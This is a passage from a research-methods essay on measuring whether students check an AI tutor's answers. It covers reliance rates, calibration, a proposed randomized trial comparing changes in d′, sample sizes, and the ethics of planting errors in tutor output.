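Another way to test students is to see what they do when they disagree with the tutor. A student answers a question, sees the tutor's answer and can then change her own. Of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequence like this. Many of the recent ones report two rates:

- Relative AI reliance is how often she switches to the tutor's answer when she was wrong and the tutor is right.
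- Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her answer when she was right and the tutor is wrong.

Suppose a student first answers 10 questions wrong that the tutor gets right, and switches to the tutor's answer on 9 of them. She also first answers 5 questions right that the tutor gets wrong, and keeps her answer on 2. She accepts good advice 90% of the time but resists bad advice only 40% of the time. A student who always followed the tutor would score 100% and 0%.

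*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both rates and for a cruder measure, the switch fraction, which is the share of all disagreements in which someone adopts the AI's answer. Here the switch fraction would be 12 out of 15, or 80%, but it doesn't show that 3 of the 12 switches were mistakes. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also distinguishes measures of how much people rely on AI from the harder question of whether they should.

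Both reliance rates leave out cases in which the student and the tutor make the same mistake. They also need adjusting when one wrong answer is better than another. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) counts a switch to a less wrong number as good reliance. By that rule, a student who changed her median from 9 to the tutor's 7 would get credit, although the right answer was 4.5. And because answering first encourages people to think, the procedure can't show whether a student would check the tutor's answer if she hadn't been asked for her own first.

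Confidence is worth measuring because students use it to decide what to check. *Knowing About Knowing* subtracts the number of questions people got right from the number they thought they had got right. If student A judged 34 claims correctly and thought she had judged 38 correctly, she was overconfident by 4. But a student could get a perfect score of 0 by being too sure of some judgements and not sure enough of others. It is more informative to ask students how confident they are in each judgement, then see whether they are right about 90% of the time when they say they are 90% sure.

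Records of what students do give the best evidence of whether they habitually check claims. A course website could log when students open a source, run a calculation or report an error. These logs would miss checks that students do in their heads or on paper, such as counting the values below a median, and would include sources they opened but didn't read. Researchers could fill some of the gaps by occasionally asking students how they decided that a claim was right, though asking too often would encourage them to check.

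### A trial of one course

Suppose a university wants to know how an AI tutor affects checking in a ten-week introductory statistics course. It could run a trial like this:

1. Researchers randomly assign students to take the course with the AI tutor or without it. The comparison group has the same teachers, exercises and study time, and uses a textbook with worked solutions.
2. Before the course, every student judges 40 claims, 8 of them false, with paper and a textbook but no AI.
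3. At the end of the course, and again two months later, every student judges a new set of 40. The researchers rotate the three sets, so that each one comes first, second and last equally often.
4. Each set includes some claims about a topic outside the course, along with a short text on it, to test whether students can check unfamiliar material.
5. After the second test, both groups spend two weeks on a new unit with the same AI tutor. It makes unannounced errors in about 2% of its claims, and the researchers record what students report, look up or correct.

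The three tests measure students' skill at checking, because they include instructions to look for errors. Students get no such instructions in the two-week unit, so it mostly measures whether they check out of habit. The comparison group also has to use the tutor in that unit, because otherwise they would have no tutor errors to catch or miss. They should practice with it first so that unfamiliarity doesn't affect the result.

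Skill and habit are worth scoring separately. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, which combines results from 194,438 people, found that people are quite good at telling true news from fact-checked false news when someone asks them to. It suggests that those who fall for false news often lack motivation rather than skill.

The main result of the trial would be the difference between the two groups' changes in d′:

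effect = (change in d′ with the AI tutor) − (change in d′ without it)

Suppose d′ rises from 0.6 to 1.2 in the AI group and from 0.6 to 1.5 in the comparison group. The AI tutor's effect is 0.6 − 0.9, or −0.3. Both versions of the course made students better at checking, but the version with the AI tutor improved their checking less. Reporting this as "AI erodes checking" would be misleading, and so would reporting only the AI group's improvement. The researchers should do the same calculation for c, to see whether either group became more suspicious or more trusting, and repeat both calculations with the delayed test.

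### How many students and how many claims

Seabrooke and colleagues tested everyone before and after the same game, and calculated that they needed 147 people for a 95% chance of detecting a change of 0.30 standard deviations. A trial that compares the changes in two separate groups needs about 290 people in each group to detect an effect of the same size.

Assigning whole classes to each group is often easier, but it requires even more students because classmates share a teacher and influence each other. If differences between classes accounted for 10% of the variation in students' gains, and each class had 25 students, the trial would need 1 + 24 × 0.10 = 3.4 times as many students, or nearly 2,000 in about 80 classes.

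With only 8 false claims on the test, student A's d′ of 1.8 also has a margin of error of about ±1.1, so even the gap between her and student B could be due to chance. A test this short is too imprecise for grading individuals, but averages over hundreds of students are much more precise. Seabrooke and colleagues used only two true and six false headlines in each test, to match the earlier study, and call such small numbers a major limitation.

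Realistic error rates make the habit of checking even harder to measure. At an error rate of 2%, a student who reads 200 claims in the two-week unit would meet about 4 errors. That is too few for her own score to mean much, but a group of 290 students would meet more than 1,100 in total.

### Getting students to try

A student who gains nothing from a test may flag a few claims at random and leave. If one group is more bored than the other, the researchers could mistake a difference in effort for a difference in skill. They could reduce this risk by making the skill tests count towards the course grade, with marks for catching false claims and deductions for rejecting true ones.

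The two-week unit should not reward students for finding errors. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward makes people less likely to miss rare targets, and Shaw and Nave's participants overrode more faulty answers when they received payment and feedback. If students earned marks for each error they reported, the unit would measure how they check when rewarded for it, but most of them use a tutor without such rewards. Their only incentive should be the ordinary one of getting their coursework right.

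### The ethics of planted errors

Planting errors means misleading students who came to learn, and some will believe the errors. In Li and colleagues' study, learners did much worse on practice problems when their chatbot made errors. The research also mostly benefits later students, so researchers can't defend the deception as good for the learner, the way a teacher might defend withholding an answer.

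Researchers sometimes go as far as making a chatbot give students false replies. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), school students built and tested their own chatbots. If a student's instructions were unclear or inconsistent, the system rewrote the chatbot's replies so that they stayed fluent but became wrong. The students couldn't turn this off, and nothing on the screen revealed it. The researchers argue that students have to see mistakes to learn about them. That is a reasonable argument for a lesson about unreliable AI, especially as the false replies stopped once a student had improved her instructions. It is weaker for a statistics course, where students expect to learn statistics.

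Evans and colleagues' study is a better model. The radiologists agreed in advance to take part, and a hospital ethics board approved the plan. If a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report on an inserted case, the system revealed that the case was part of the study. None of them reported recognising an inserted case before that. People can therefore consent to inserted cases without knowing which ones they are, at least when the cases are rare and spread over many months.

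A university could tell students at the start of the year that a study will include some planted errors, without saying when, and let them opt out without penalty. For younger pupils, it should ask parents as well. The researchers should keep the errors out of anything that affects safety or grades, and confirm an error as soon as a student reports it. After the unit, they should show students every error they saw, explain what was wrong with it and test whether they have understood. Seabrooke and colleagues did part of this when they showed participants the fake headlines again and said they were all fake.

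These protections make the measurement somewhat less realistic. Students who know that errors are coming may check more than usual, and correcting errors every day would keep reminding them. Waiting two weeks to correct errors shows students' habits more accurately but leaves false beliefs in place for longer. The delay is easier to justify for a misquoted date than for a wrong method that students will use in the next lesson.

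The researchers could avoid planting errors by studying the ones the tutor makes anyway. If a tutor sent 10,000 messages and 2% contained an error, experts could find about 200 errors by reading all the messages afterwards, then check which ones students had reported or corrected. This misleads nobody on purpose, and the errors are realistic. However, it takes a lot of expert time, and the two groups might encounter errors of different kinds or difficulty.

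### What existing studies have covered

Researchers have used most parts of this trial, but in separate studies. Bastani and colleagues used random assignment and an unaided test, and Contractor and Reyes included a delayed test, but both teams measured knowledge of the subject rather than the ability to check claims. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions came closer to measuring that ability.

Li and colleagues' experiment with planted errors is the best study of the habit of checking, though it lacked full random assignment. Deutsch and Oca's survey recorded both hits and false alarms, but it tested skill at checking rather than habit. Pooling all their students' judgements gives a d′ of about 2.2 and a c of about −0.3, so the students were good at telling right answers from wrong ones but a little too ready to reject answers.

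The Canadian and Swedish studies of lessons about online information include delayed tests of checking, but not of checking a tutor's explanations. The study of radiologists is still the closest example of testing with unannounced errors at a realistic rate. None of these studies compares the change in d′ between students who took a course with an AI tutor and those who took it without one.

Researchers who are already randomly assigning students to courses with and without an AI tutor could start filling this gap without running the whole trial, by adding the 40-claim test at the beginning and end of each course. The test would take each student perhaps an hour in total and involve no deception, because researchers would tell students in the instructions that some of the claims are false.
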